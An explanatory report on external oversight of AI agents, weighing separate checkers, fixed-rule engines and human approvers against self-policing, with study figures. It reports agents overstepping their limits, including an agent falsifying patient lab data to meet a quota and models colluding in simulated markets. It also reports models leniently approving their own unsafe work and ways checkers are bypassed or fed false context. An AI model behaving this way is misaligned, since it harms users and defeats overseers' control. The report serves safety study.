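# External governance of AI agents: whether separating oversight from the acting model improves safety, and what the overseer cannot see

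## The acting model, the governance layer and the argument for separating them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, change files and send data as well as answer questions. External governance gives something outside the model the power to allow, block, pause or escalate what the model tries to do. This can be a list of rules, a second language model, a person or an outside organisation. The alternative is self-policing, in which the agent judges its own actions in the same context in which it produced them. Much recent writing on agents treats the outside check as more reliable, which is plausible but depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

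The acting model, or agent, is the language model that plans and acts. A tool call is the agent's request to use a tool. The governance layer is the component outside the agent, and the checker is the part of that layer that judges an action. An overseer is whoever relies on the checker's verdicts and is responsible for the agent, or an outside body that examines the agent and the checker.

### How an agent acts

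Software around the model runs a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents the loop used in its coding agent, Claude Code. The software sends the model the user's instruction, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The software executes the calls, adds the results to the conversation and returns it to the model for another reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. That takes four turns, but a larger task can take dozens of tool calls. GitHub describes the same division of labour in its Copilot agent, where the command-line program mechanically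 executes the model's tool calls and the model determines when to stop.

The model acts only by sending requests that ordinary software carries out, so a checker can review each request before it takes effect. There is also a reason to distrust self-policing, which is that the same context holds the user's words, the agent's earlier reasoning, the output of every tool, and any prompt injection, meaning instructions that somebody has hidden in material the agent reads. A bad guess on the second turn is still there on the tenth, and by then it may read like an established fact. The user's own instructions are less secure, because the software replaces older messages with a summary when the context nears its limit, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive.

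### "Cancel my job"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user told the agent "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it.

Anthropic objects that the user may have meant a different job, and that this one could have belonged to somebody else. It does not claim that the job was the wrong one. Nothing in the case suggests hostile aims. The agent was trying to do what the user asked and guessed at what the instruction left out. Cases like this are hard for any checker to judge, because the action is ordinary and only its target is in doubt.

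### Degrees of separation

"Separate" can mean at least four things. A checker can work from a different context, without seeing the agent's reasoning. It can run on different weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. It can have authority that the agent lacks, so that the agent's action cannot take effect without the checker's verdict and the agent cannot change how the checker reaches it. It can also answer to someone whose interests differ from those of the people who want the task done.

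| Arrangement | Context | Weights | Authority | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the agent's prompt | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Self-check in the same conversation | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Same model in a fresh context | Separate | Shared | Separate only if software enforces the verdict | Shared |
| Different model | Separate | Separate | Separate only if software enforces the verdict | Usually shared |
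| Fixed rules in a separate process | Separate | None involved | Separate if the agent cannot edit the rules | Those of the rules' author |
| Human approver | Separate | None involved | Separate | Often shared, if the approver is the user |
| Outside organisation | Separate | Separate | Varies; many only review | Separate, at least in part |

Suppose the user had written "never delete a job you did not start" in the project's instruction file. Claude Code loads that file at the start of every session, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the model treats it as context and that nothing enforces it. Long files reduce compliance, and when two rules conflict the model may follow either. More generally, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that a prompt can steer what an agent proposes but does not settle what the agent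 has authority to do. A self-check in the same conversation adds little beyond an extra step, because the model's earlier guess is still in its context when it answers "is this the right job?"

A fresh context removes the guess unless the agent passes it on. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes subagents, helper sessions that run in an isolated context and return only a final message. If the main agent writes the helper's brief, it may already have replaced "the user's job" with "job abc123". Anthropic's engineers noticed a version of this problem. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's normally would, so every task looks authorised. Using a different model changes the weights as well as the context. Claude Code's auto mode does this by sending riskier tool calls to a separate classifier model before they run.

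When fixed rules run in a separate process, no language model takes part in the verdict. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts each outgoing action and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A logic engine compares these with the written policy and returns permit, prohibit or a default denial, which also covers timeouts and missing rules. The surrounding software then applies the verdict. Policy queries took under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements, so speed is not a strong objection to checking every call.

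A human approver has authority that no prompt can confer, and in the example only the user knows which job "my job" meant. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at IBM that checks the model's code for sensitive tools and pauses until a person confirms. That person may confirm without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session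 is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as the prompts repeat.

An outside organisation can separate interests too. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that an irreversible action go ahead only when a different outside authority has attested to each of its preconditions, so that the decision never rests entirely on the agent or any one gatekeeper. For the cancelled job, the cluster's operator might attest to who owns it. Outside organisations can also test the checker, as Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did by attacking auto mode with synthetic cases. Such a firm has its own interests, presumably including being invited back.

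Separating authority takes more than adding components. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two payment systems with the same number of parts. In one, a single party controls the agent, the policy service, the credentials and the interface to the ledger, so it can propose, approve and post a transfer. In the other, a second party controls the final step, so the first cannot complete a transfer alone. Similarly, a checker for cluster jobs is not a separate authority if the agent's own credentials can change the checker's settings.

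### When the checker acts, and how it judges

A blocking checker gives its verdict before the tool call takes effect, while a reviewing checker reads the record afterwards, when it has more time and can see consequences, such as a complaint from the colleague whose job was deleted. A later review can support discipline, repair and better rules, but it cannot restore the lost computation. How much that matters depends on whether the action can be reversed. Claude Code allows file edits inside the project folder without running its model-based checker because people can review those edits later through version control, but there is no comparable way to recover a running job after it is deleted.

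Fixed rules and model judgement also fail in different ways. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same input, and an overseer can read it in advance, but it can use only facts that the system records. A rule that lets an agent delete a job only if the cluster lists the requesting user as its owner would have protected a colleague's job, but not the user's second job, because no database field records which job the user meant. A model-based checker can compare the request "cancel my job" with the proposed deletion and detect that the user never named that target. But the checker's verdict is itself a language model's output, so somebody has to measure its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks).

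*Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns embodied agents that keep learning, concludes that learned judgement can inform authorisation but cannot be its only basis. It guarantees that the fixed layer's permission boundary will hold however wrong the agent's judgement becomes, provided the component that verifies permissions is sound. Reliable enforcement does not make a policy wise, since a system can enforce a bad policy perfectly, as *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out. In practice, designers use fixed rules for what they can specify and a model for the rest.

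### The argument and its five premises

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that once an attack, a faulty set-up or gradual drift has affected an agent, the agent "cannot be the sole authority over its own limits". In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) defend the same idea against the objection that better models will make outside structure unnecessary. They reply that a better model is only more likely to behave well, whereas a spending limit or an audit trail has to hold whatever the model does. They compare self-governance to letting a brilliant lawyer draft a contract and then act as sole judge of any dispute over it.

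The reply is convincing for spending limits and audit trails. It is less convincing for the cancelled job, where the difficulty is knowing what the user meant, because an outside checker may also have to guess. If that checker is a language model, its verdicts are as probabilistic as the agent's decisions.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues for building governance into the agent's reasoning, because external enforcement intercepts an action only after the reasoning behind it is complete. IBM's results suggest that such guidance is useful. When Shlomov and colleagues added five policies, including step-by-step procedures and warnings about unreliable tools, one model's success rate on 26 business tasks rose from 46.2% to 78.2%, though this measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm. The agent may also hold evidence that its actions do not reveal, for example that two jobs had almost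 equally good names. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* accordingly treats internal regulation as necessary but insufficient, and *Think Before You Act* presents its framework as a complement to system-level monitoring, so the dispute is mostly over how much to rely on external checks.

Spelled out, the argument for relying on it has five premises:

1. An agent is a poor judge of its own actions.
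2. A separate checker errs on different cases.
3. Every consequential action reaches the checker before it takes effect, a property that security engineers call complete mediation, and the agent cannot alter the checker.
4. What the checker sees suffices to tell bad actions from acceptable ones.
5. False alarms, and the greater autonomy that the check encourages, do not use up the gain.

If all five conditions hold, a separate check makes the agent safer than self-policing would. The cancelled job is an example of what happens when one of them fails.

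As for the first, an agent that judged its own actions well would have noticed it was guessing and asked the user which job to cancel. The checker would then have nothing to catch and would only delay some legitimate cancellations.

The second fails if the checker, like the agent, infers that the closest name must be the intended job. Two judges have correlated errors when they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and this can cancel the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose the agent's self-check and the outside checker each pass one dangerous action in ten. One in a hundred gets past both if their errors are unrelated, but one in ten still does if they err on exactly the same cases.

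A checker cannot stop a deletion that never reaches it. Claude Code users can grant standing permission for whole classes of command, and Anthropic suspends the broadest of these permissions in auto mode because they would let commands bypass the checker. It concedes that its list of such permissions will inevitably be incomplete. The third premise also concerns tampering. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes keeping the rules in a repository that agents cannot write to and requiring two people to approve any change.

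The fourth premise can fail even with the checker in place. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier in the cluster's records or made it up. It can block the deletion as a precaution, but on the same evidence it would also block the deletion of the right job. Giving the checker more information does not necessarily help, because that information may come from the agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* notes that when an agent falsifies the context it passes on, even a fixed-rule checker returns a verdict that is perfectly consistent but false.

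The fifth premise concerns how people respond to a checker. One that stops every cancellation until the user types out a job number will annoy users into switching it off. Users readily do this with permission prompts. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts disabled. A checker that works smoothly is also risky, because its owners let the agent do more. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that gradually relaxed confirmation requirements and raised autonomy thresholds, until a system had the powers of a high-risk deployment but still ran under the rules of a cautious pilot.

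Invented numbers can illustrate how large that effect would have to be. If nine in ten dangerous actions reach the checker and it misses one in ten of those, it stops 81% of all dangerous actions and the other 19% take effect. If the owners respond by giving the agent so much more unsupervised work that it attempts more than about 5.3 times as many dangerous actions, more of them will take effect than if there had been no checker and no extra work. An increase that large is plausible for an agent that used to stop for approval every few minutes and now runs overnight.

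## How reliably a model judges its own actions

The first premise is that an agent is a poor judge of its own actions. Experimenters can test this fairly directly by keeping an action fixed and changing only where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own output than when a user presented it in a new conversation, a difference the researchers call self-attribution bias.

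### The same action in different contexts

The experiments used three formats. In the baseline, a user opens a new conversation, presents a code patch or a proposed action, and asks the model to rate it on a ten-point scale. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the action is in an earlier reply from the model, and the user asks for the rating in a follow-up question. Developers have a reason to prefer this last format, which costs less than a new conversation because the software can reuse computation already done on the shared context.

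Two of the four main datasets concern code. In one, the model must fix real software issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses each project's own tests to check whether a patch works. The other contains prompt injections, and the researchers kept only patches in which the model had followed the injection and written a security flaw, so every patch should be rated poorly. The other two concern tool use. One has 200 prepared scenarios with phishing emails, fake warnings and some legitimate notifications, and the other is a simulated office in which the model can forward confidential documents.

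The SWE-bench patches come with an objective verdict, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. Their measure was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*r*<sub>working</sub> > *r*<sub>broken</sub>) + ½ P(*r*<sub>working</sub> = *r*<sub>broken</sub>)

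An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model ranked every working patch above every broken one. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the model rated the patch in a new conversation. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, the model would put about one in the wrong order in a new conversation, eleven in the same turn and eight in a later turn.

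AUROC dropped because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. AUROC misses some of the harm, because it would stay the same if every rating rose by two points, but a team that merges anything rated 7 or higher would then merge more broken code. Approval decisions show the harm more directly. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection when the patch was presented as its own work.

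In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had disclosed the document itself. Reversals in the other direction, where a model judged its own action more harshly, were five to ten times rarer. A small average shift can therefore hide a few very large errors, which are the cases where a check matters most.

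Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened the model's bias in judging its own actions, but not consistently enough for a developer to rely on it.

All ten models showed the bias in some settings but not all, and it tended to be stronger in smaller and openly released models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks were short. The tests did not include sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software replaces old messages with summaries. The bias could therefore be larger or smaller in a current agent that has worked for several hours.

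### How much a fresh context helps

In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, models favoured an action when the layout of the conversation implied that they had produced it, and the bias was strongest when they had in fact just done so. When the researchers kept the baseline format and only told the model that it, or another model, had written the patch, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. This suggests that the bias does not come from the model knowing that the action is its own.

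Starting a new conversation with the same weights removes much of the bias, and the researchers describe the failures as relatively easy to avoid this way. This weakens the case for a second model, at least as a fix for this fault. Of the four kinds of separation (context, weights, authority and interests), separating context is the easiest to arrange and seems to account for most of the improvement here.

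In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) placed twelve models in 40 simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero to 62.8%, depending on the model. The researchers then asked each model to judge the record of its own violations. The eleven models that had committed any judged 247 of their 298 violations (83%) to be wrong, with individual models ranging from 61% to 96%. The models could therefore usually recognise their violations, but did not act on that ability while pursuing the target.

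A fresh-context check by the same model would have missed about one violation in six, even though the judges saw the complete record and a scoring guide. A checker that blocks actions has to decide before the consequences are visible. The 83% detection rate also doesn't show how many harmless runs the judges would have wrongly flagged as violations.

The need for a check also depends on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, although the researchers calculate that this is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% of scenarios. Upgrading to a newer model does not always reduce violations. Across nine product families, the violation rate fell in five and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

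A smaller experiment found much less benefit from a fresh context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the review found. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a review in the original session, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session did worse, at 21.7%. The first version of the paper claimed a larger advantage for new sessions, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the remaining same-model records are also unverified.

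The two results are compatible because Song planted the errors, rather than testing mistakes that the model had made and then defended. An earlier finding by Tsui, which Song cites, suggests that this difference matters. On average, 14 open models without special reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Even in a new session, the model in Song's study found only 27% of the planted errors. A new session can remove a bias, but the model must still be able to find the fault. A different model may help with that. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together found more planted errors than two reviews by the same model.

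### Why prepared tests make self-checks look better

A developer would normally test a self-checker on a fixed set of good and bad actions, which is easy to label and reuse. Khullar and colleagues found that this procedure can hide the bias. When a model rated prepared patches that another model had written but that were presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. On patches it had written itself, its AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92.

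The rater changed along with the origin of the patch in this comparison, since the 0.99 comes from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches and the lower values come from GPT-5 rating its own. However, the researchers also tested many pairings of author and rater, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where both were the same model. This makes it hard to attribute the gap to one lenient rater or to the wording of the follow-up question, which was the same for every pairing.

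Prepared tests can still reveal the effect. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably even though none of the actions came from the model under test. Even so, a team that relies on self-review should measure it on actions the agent has just taken, in the format the deployed system uses. Otherwise, the team may choose an approval threshold that looks strict in testing but lets through many more bad actions in use.

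### Mistakes that reach both the action and the check

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model treats its own work. Self-policing has another weakness that would remain even if the agent were perfectly impartial, because the agent checks an action using the same context it used to choose it. If something in that context is false, the agent can choose a wrong action and then approve it without any further error of reasoning.

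Prompt injection may have contributed to the fivefold rise in approvals, because the context in which the model wrote each unsafe patch also contained the planted instructions. Authorship probably contributed too, since the rating model was lenient about unsafe code mainly when it had written the patch itself.

The misleading material may also come from the agent's own reasoning. One agent in the study by Li and colleagues had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but an honest screening found only 30. Without evidence, the agent decided that the laboratory values of the other 25 were probably data entry errors and overwrote them. If the agent were later asked in a self-check whether it had falsified patient data, its context would describe the changes as corrections.

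In a case analysis in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents rarely defied a rule immediately. After repeated obstacles, they began to describe a firm constraint as a negotiable guideline. When they faced the same obstacles but the task wasn't urgent, they kept to the rule and explained that no permitted option existed. Checking each action against the rules helps little if the agent has already rewritten those rules in its own account of the task.

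An agent may also lack a fact it needs to judge its action. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder temporarily contains a staffing document that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing visible to the agent indicates this. The user means well and the agent does what the user asked, but sharing the folder breaks company policy.

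Across 60 such cases, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each carried out 54 to 59 violations. They also mishandled two to eight of 60 harmless cases. A self-check could hardly have prevented most of the violations, because the decisive fact was not in the context. A copy of the model in a fresh context would have the same problem, as would many outside checkers. For example, a filter that looked only at the content of the messages and documents was 68.8% accurate. Wu and Gong's checker, which consulted the company's records about people, documents and permissions before each outgoing action, was 93.0% accurate.

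The cases and the checker were designed together, with rules that cover all eight types of violation in the test, and the paper presents the result as what is possible under favourable conditions. The improvement also came from the records, not just from placing the check outside the agent. An owner could instead show the agent the same records. That would probably prevent some violations, but it would give the agent access to more confidential information, and the agent could still misapply the records or act on a prompt injection.

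### Governance inside the agent's reasoning

*Think Before You Act* makes the strongest available case for the opposite approach. It argues that an outside rule engine enforces the cases written into it, whereas an agent that reasons about a rule's purpose can apply the rule to unforeseen cases. The comparison is with a good employee, who does not wait for the compliance department to object and can work out what a policy requires in an unfamiliar situation.

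The framework turns this into a procedure that the agent must follow before any consequential action:

1. It identifies the action it intends to take.
2. It reviews the rules that apply.
3. It reasons explicitly about whether they permit the action.
4. It decides to proceed, to correct its plan and start the procedure again, or to hand the decision to a person.

The rules come in four layers. Global rules apply to every agent, workflow rules to all agents in one process, and agent rules to a particular role, while situational rules apply only during events such as an audit or a supply disruption. An action must satisfy every layer that applies, and if two layers conflict, the higher one prevails. Each rule comes with its reason so the agent can judge what the rule is meant to prevent.

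This system is partly external. A separate server stores the rules and keeps a log of the agent's reasoning, and a small program inserts the relevant rules into the agent's prompt before each call to the model. But the agent itself judges each action, in the same context in which it planned it, so this report counts the system as self-policing.

The case study is a supermarket supply chain with four agents, which forecast demand, order goods, deal with suppliers and restock. The evaluation covers four scenarios, each run ten times with varied wording. The agents reached the correct decision in 38 of the 40 runs, at an average of 0.65 seconds per action. They handed 19 decisions to a person, and all 19 warranted it.

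That last figure measures precision, so it counts only the decisions that the agents escalated. In one of the twenty runs that called for escalation, the agent failed to escalate a $45,000 purchase order. Two rules applied to the order, one requiring human approval for any order above $10,000 and the other requiring human confirmation of every irreversible action. That scenario was run ten times, and one failure in ten runs is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A fixed check of the order's value against the $10,000 limit would have stopped the order every time it reached the check.

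The explanation *Think Before You Act* gives for its two errors is more damaging than their number. In both, the agent had the correct rules available and recognised that the action was in tension with them, but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. The paper compares this to moral disengagement, the psychological process in which people talk themselves out of their own standards. Both errors are examples of the shared failure described above, because the reasoning that should have stopped the action went wrong along with the plan.

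The paper also concludes that agents comply more consistently and robustly when governance is embedded in their reasoning than when it is enforced from outside. The experiment cannot show this because it did not test an external layer on the same scenarios. Its only baseline was a version without governance, used to measure the delay.

The evidence also does not support the claim about unforeseen cases. In the paper's example, a crafted input led an agent towards a supplier missing from the verified registry, and the agent chose a verified one instead. But the rule allowed contact only with suppliers in the registry, so a simple lookup would have flagged the unverified supplier, although it would not have found the alternative. A real test would use situations that the written rules do not settle, and independent people would decide in advance what the purpose of each rule requires.

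### How far the comparison with employees goes

Research on organisations gives the analogy some support. *Think Before You Act* cites work suggesting that people who understand and accept a rule follow it more reliably than people who obey because somebody is watching. People who obey only because they are watched tend to stop obeying when the surveillance ends.

That psychological finding applies only partly to software. An employee can wait until the supervisor has left, but an agent has no such opportunity when a checker intercepts every tool call. If some calls bypass the checker, the agent can use them to act unsupervised. The finding is therefore a better argument against occasional audits than against checking every action.

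The paper acknowledges three differences between employees and language models. People acquire norms over years and keep them, whereas the agent reads the rules afresh in each session. A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Finally, people can give in to social pressure but generally resist crude attempts to talk them out of their principles, whereas a prompt injection can sometimes make a model abandon its principles. For applications that need a guaranteed result, the paper recommends a deterministic enforcement layer as a secondary safeguard.

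The paper's concession about memory has wider implications than the paper acknowledges. An agent that receives its rules in a prompt resembles a temporary worker handed a manual at the start of each shift. Training a model to follow principles, which the paper treats as a separate approach, is closer to what psychologists mean by internalisation. Even with loyal and well-trained staff, companies commonly require a second signature on large payments, because it protects against honest mistakes as well as dishonesty.

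### Comparing rules in the prompt with an outside check

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2026) makes the comparison that *Think Before You Act* lacks. It compares an agent that had the policy in its prompt with outside checkers that judged fixed tool calls from an agent that had never seen the policy. The policies included spending limits, restricted records and dual approval. Half of the test episodes contained requests that should lead to a violation, and half were harmless. Every violation involved a tool that the agent could legitimately use, so detecting one required examining the details of the call.

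In each cell of the table, the first figure comes from scenarios similar to those used for training, and the second comes from less familiar groups of scenarios. Shang and colleagues trained only the last checker.

| Who applies the policy | Episodes in which a violation took effect | Harmless episodes refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy) | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
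| The agent (Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy) | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, an existing specialised checker | 32.5% / 28.3% | 2.8% / 0.7% |
| GPT-6-luna as checker | 16.6% / 13.8% | 15.1% / 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as checker | 10.5% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as checker, before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B as checker, after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

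Telling the agent the rules made by far the largest difference, which supports the case for internal governance. The trained checker did better than the informed agent on both measures, with 40–44% fewer violations. Several other checkers did no better than the agent, and some did much worse. Separating the checker from the agent therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement, and the quality of the checker matters at least as much.

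The training and test cases drew on the same ten families of policy, and Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that an executable rule could decide. Outside enforcement should be strongest under these conditions. The results don't show whether an agent would handle a situation the policy's author did not foresee better than a trained checker would.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language models running competing firms in simulated markets, where they could raise their profits by dividing the market between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and in 5.6% when software outside the models monitored the public results and imposed published sanctions. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. The software changed the consequences of collusion but left the decisions to the models, so this form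 of external governance works through the agent's own reasoning.

An outside checker can raise an agent's task success even though it blocks some actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a checker that applies formal rules to each relevant action. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on simulated airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Presumably an agent that is refused can often try a permitted route. In a separate test that relied on instructions in the prompt, data leaked in all five attack trials.

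Some evidence favours rules that agents write themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents adopted by discussion and vote with imposed rules that an automated search had found in advance. The imposed rules did better in tasks that required collective action but not in two-party negotiations, and they proved brittle when the incentives changed. The agents that wrote their own rules never proposed punishment in thirty runs. The experiment concerns who writes the rules more than who enforces them, but *Think Before You Act* would predict the brittleness of the imposed rules.

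The approaches can be combined, and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), which concerns agents that run buildings, calls them "complements, not rivals". In the supply-chain case, a fixed check could enforce the $10,000 limit and the supplier registry, while the agent looks for a permitted alternative and raises doubts that no written rule covers. The agent's reasoning would then be a second safeguard against bad actions.

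The figures from Shang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the possible gain from having the trained checker review the actions of the agent informed of the policy. Suppose each kept the error rate it had on the more familiar scenarios. If their errors were unrelated, violations would take effect in about 1.2% of the episodes designed to produce them. If the checker missed only violations that the agent also let through, the figure would be 8.2%, the same as for the checker alone. If their false alarms were unrelated, one or the other would refuse legitimate work in nearly 16% of harmless episodes, more than either would alone.

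## Whether the checker's errors differ from the agent's

The last estimate ranged from 1.2% to 8.2%, depending entirely on how often the checker misses the same violations as the agent. The second premise is that this overlap is small. Giving the checker a separate context or different weights does not guarantee that, so somebody has to measure the overlap.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose an agent and a checker judge the same dangerous actions, and each fails when it would let one through. Call their miss rates *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub>. Their errors are independent if learning that the agent failed on an action does not change the chance that the checker also failed on it. The chance that both fail is then the product of the two rates:

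P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>C</sub>

If their errors are correlated, there is a second term:

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> *p*<sub>C</sub> + ρ √[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) *p*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)]

The correlation between the agent's failures and the checker's, ρ, is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same actions. If each misses 10%, both fail on 1% of actions at ρ = 0, on 1.9% at ρ = 0.1 and on 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. The same correlation multiplies joint failures by more when both are more accurate. If each misses only 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about eleven times as common as it would be if their errors were independent.

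Dividing the result by *p*<sub>A</sub> gives the share of the agent's failures that the checker misses, which is the number an overseer needs. A checker's miss rate on a general test set equals that share only if its errors are independent of the agent's.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 trial, described earlier, allows this kind of calculation for a human and an automatic checker. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared these decisions with the verdicts of auto mode's checker on the same commands.

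The testers blocked 143 commands and the checker blocked 937. The checker alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both the testers and the checker (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053), but 110 did. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the checker missed and about 15% of those that it caught, a correlation of about 0.09. Anthropic did not publish this comparison, which is calculated from its four counts.

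The most likely common cause is that some commands look harmless to both a person and a model. Fatigue is a poor explanation because the testers' block rate fell over a session while the checker's stayed flat. The excess of ten commands is more than chance would usually produce in 1,053 unrelated cases. However, Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few difficult ones that recurred often could account for the excess.

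The testers' inattention was a bigger problem in this trial than the errors they shared with the checker. Adding the testers to the checker would have reduced the number of commands that got through from 116 to 110. Equally inattentive testers whose errors were independent of the checker's would have reduced it to about 100. Independent testers who blocked nine commands in ten would have reduced it to about 12. An overseer who wants human approval to stop more commands should therefore address inattention before shared errors.

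The trial also reports no false-alarm rate for either side. It used only clearly dangerous commands, so it does not cover ambiguous cases such as the cancelled job. People may also be better at judging larger decisions. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

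### Why separate development is not enough

Long before language models, engineers hoped to get independent errors from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether the errors were independent. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it. In 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

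Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. All the shared faults that the researchers had identified involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers geographically had not prevented those faults. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

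Knight and Leveson suggest that different people may make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They limit their conclusion to the one application they studied. Still, there is less reason to expect independent errors from language models than from the students in their experiment, because developers train their models on overlapping text and often with similar methods.

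### How many errors models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Some of the excess presumably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But on a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and it rose with the models' accuracy even after the researchers controlled for these shared features.

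A judge that would have chosen the same wrong answer as the agent is likely to mark it as right. Kim and colleagues simulated judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

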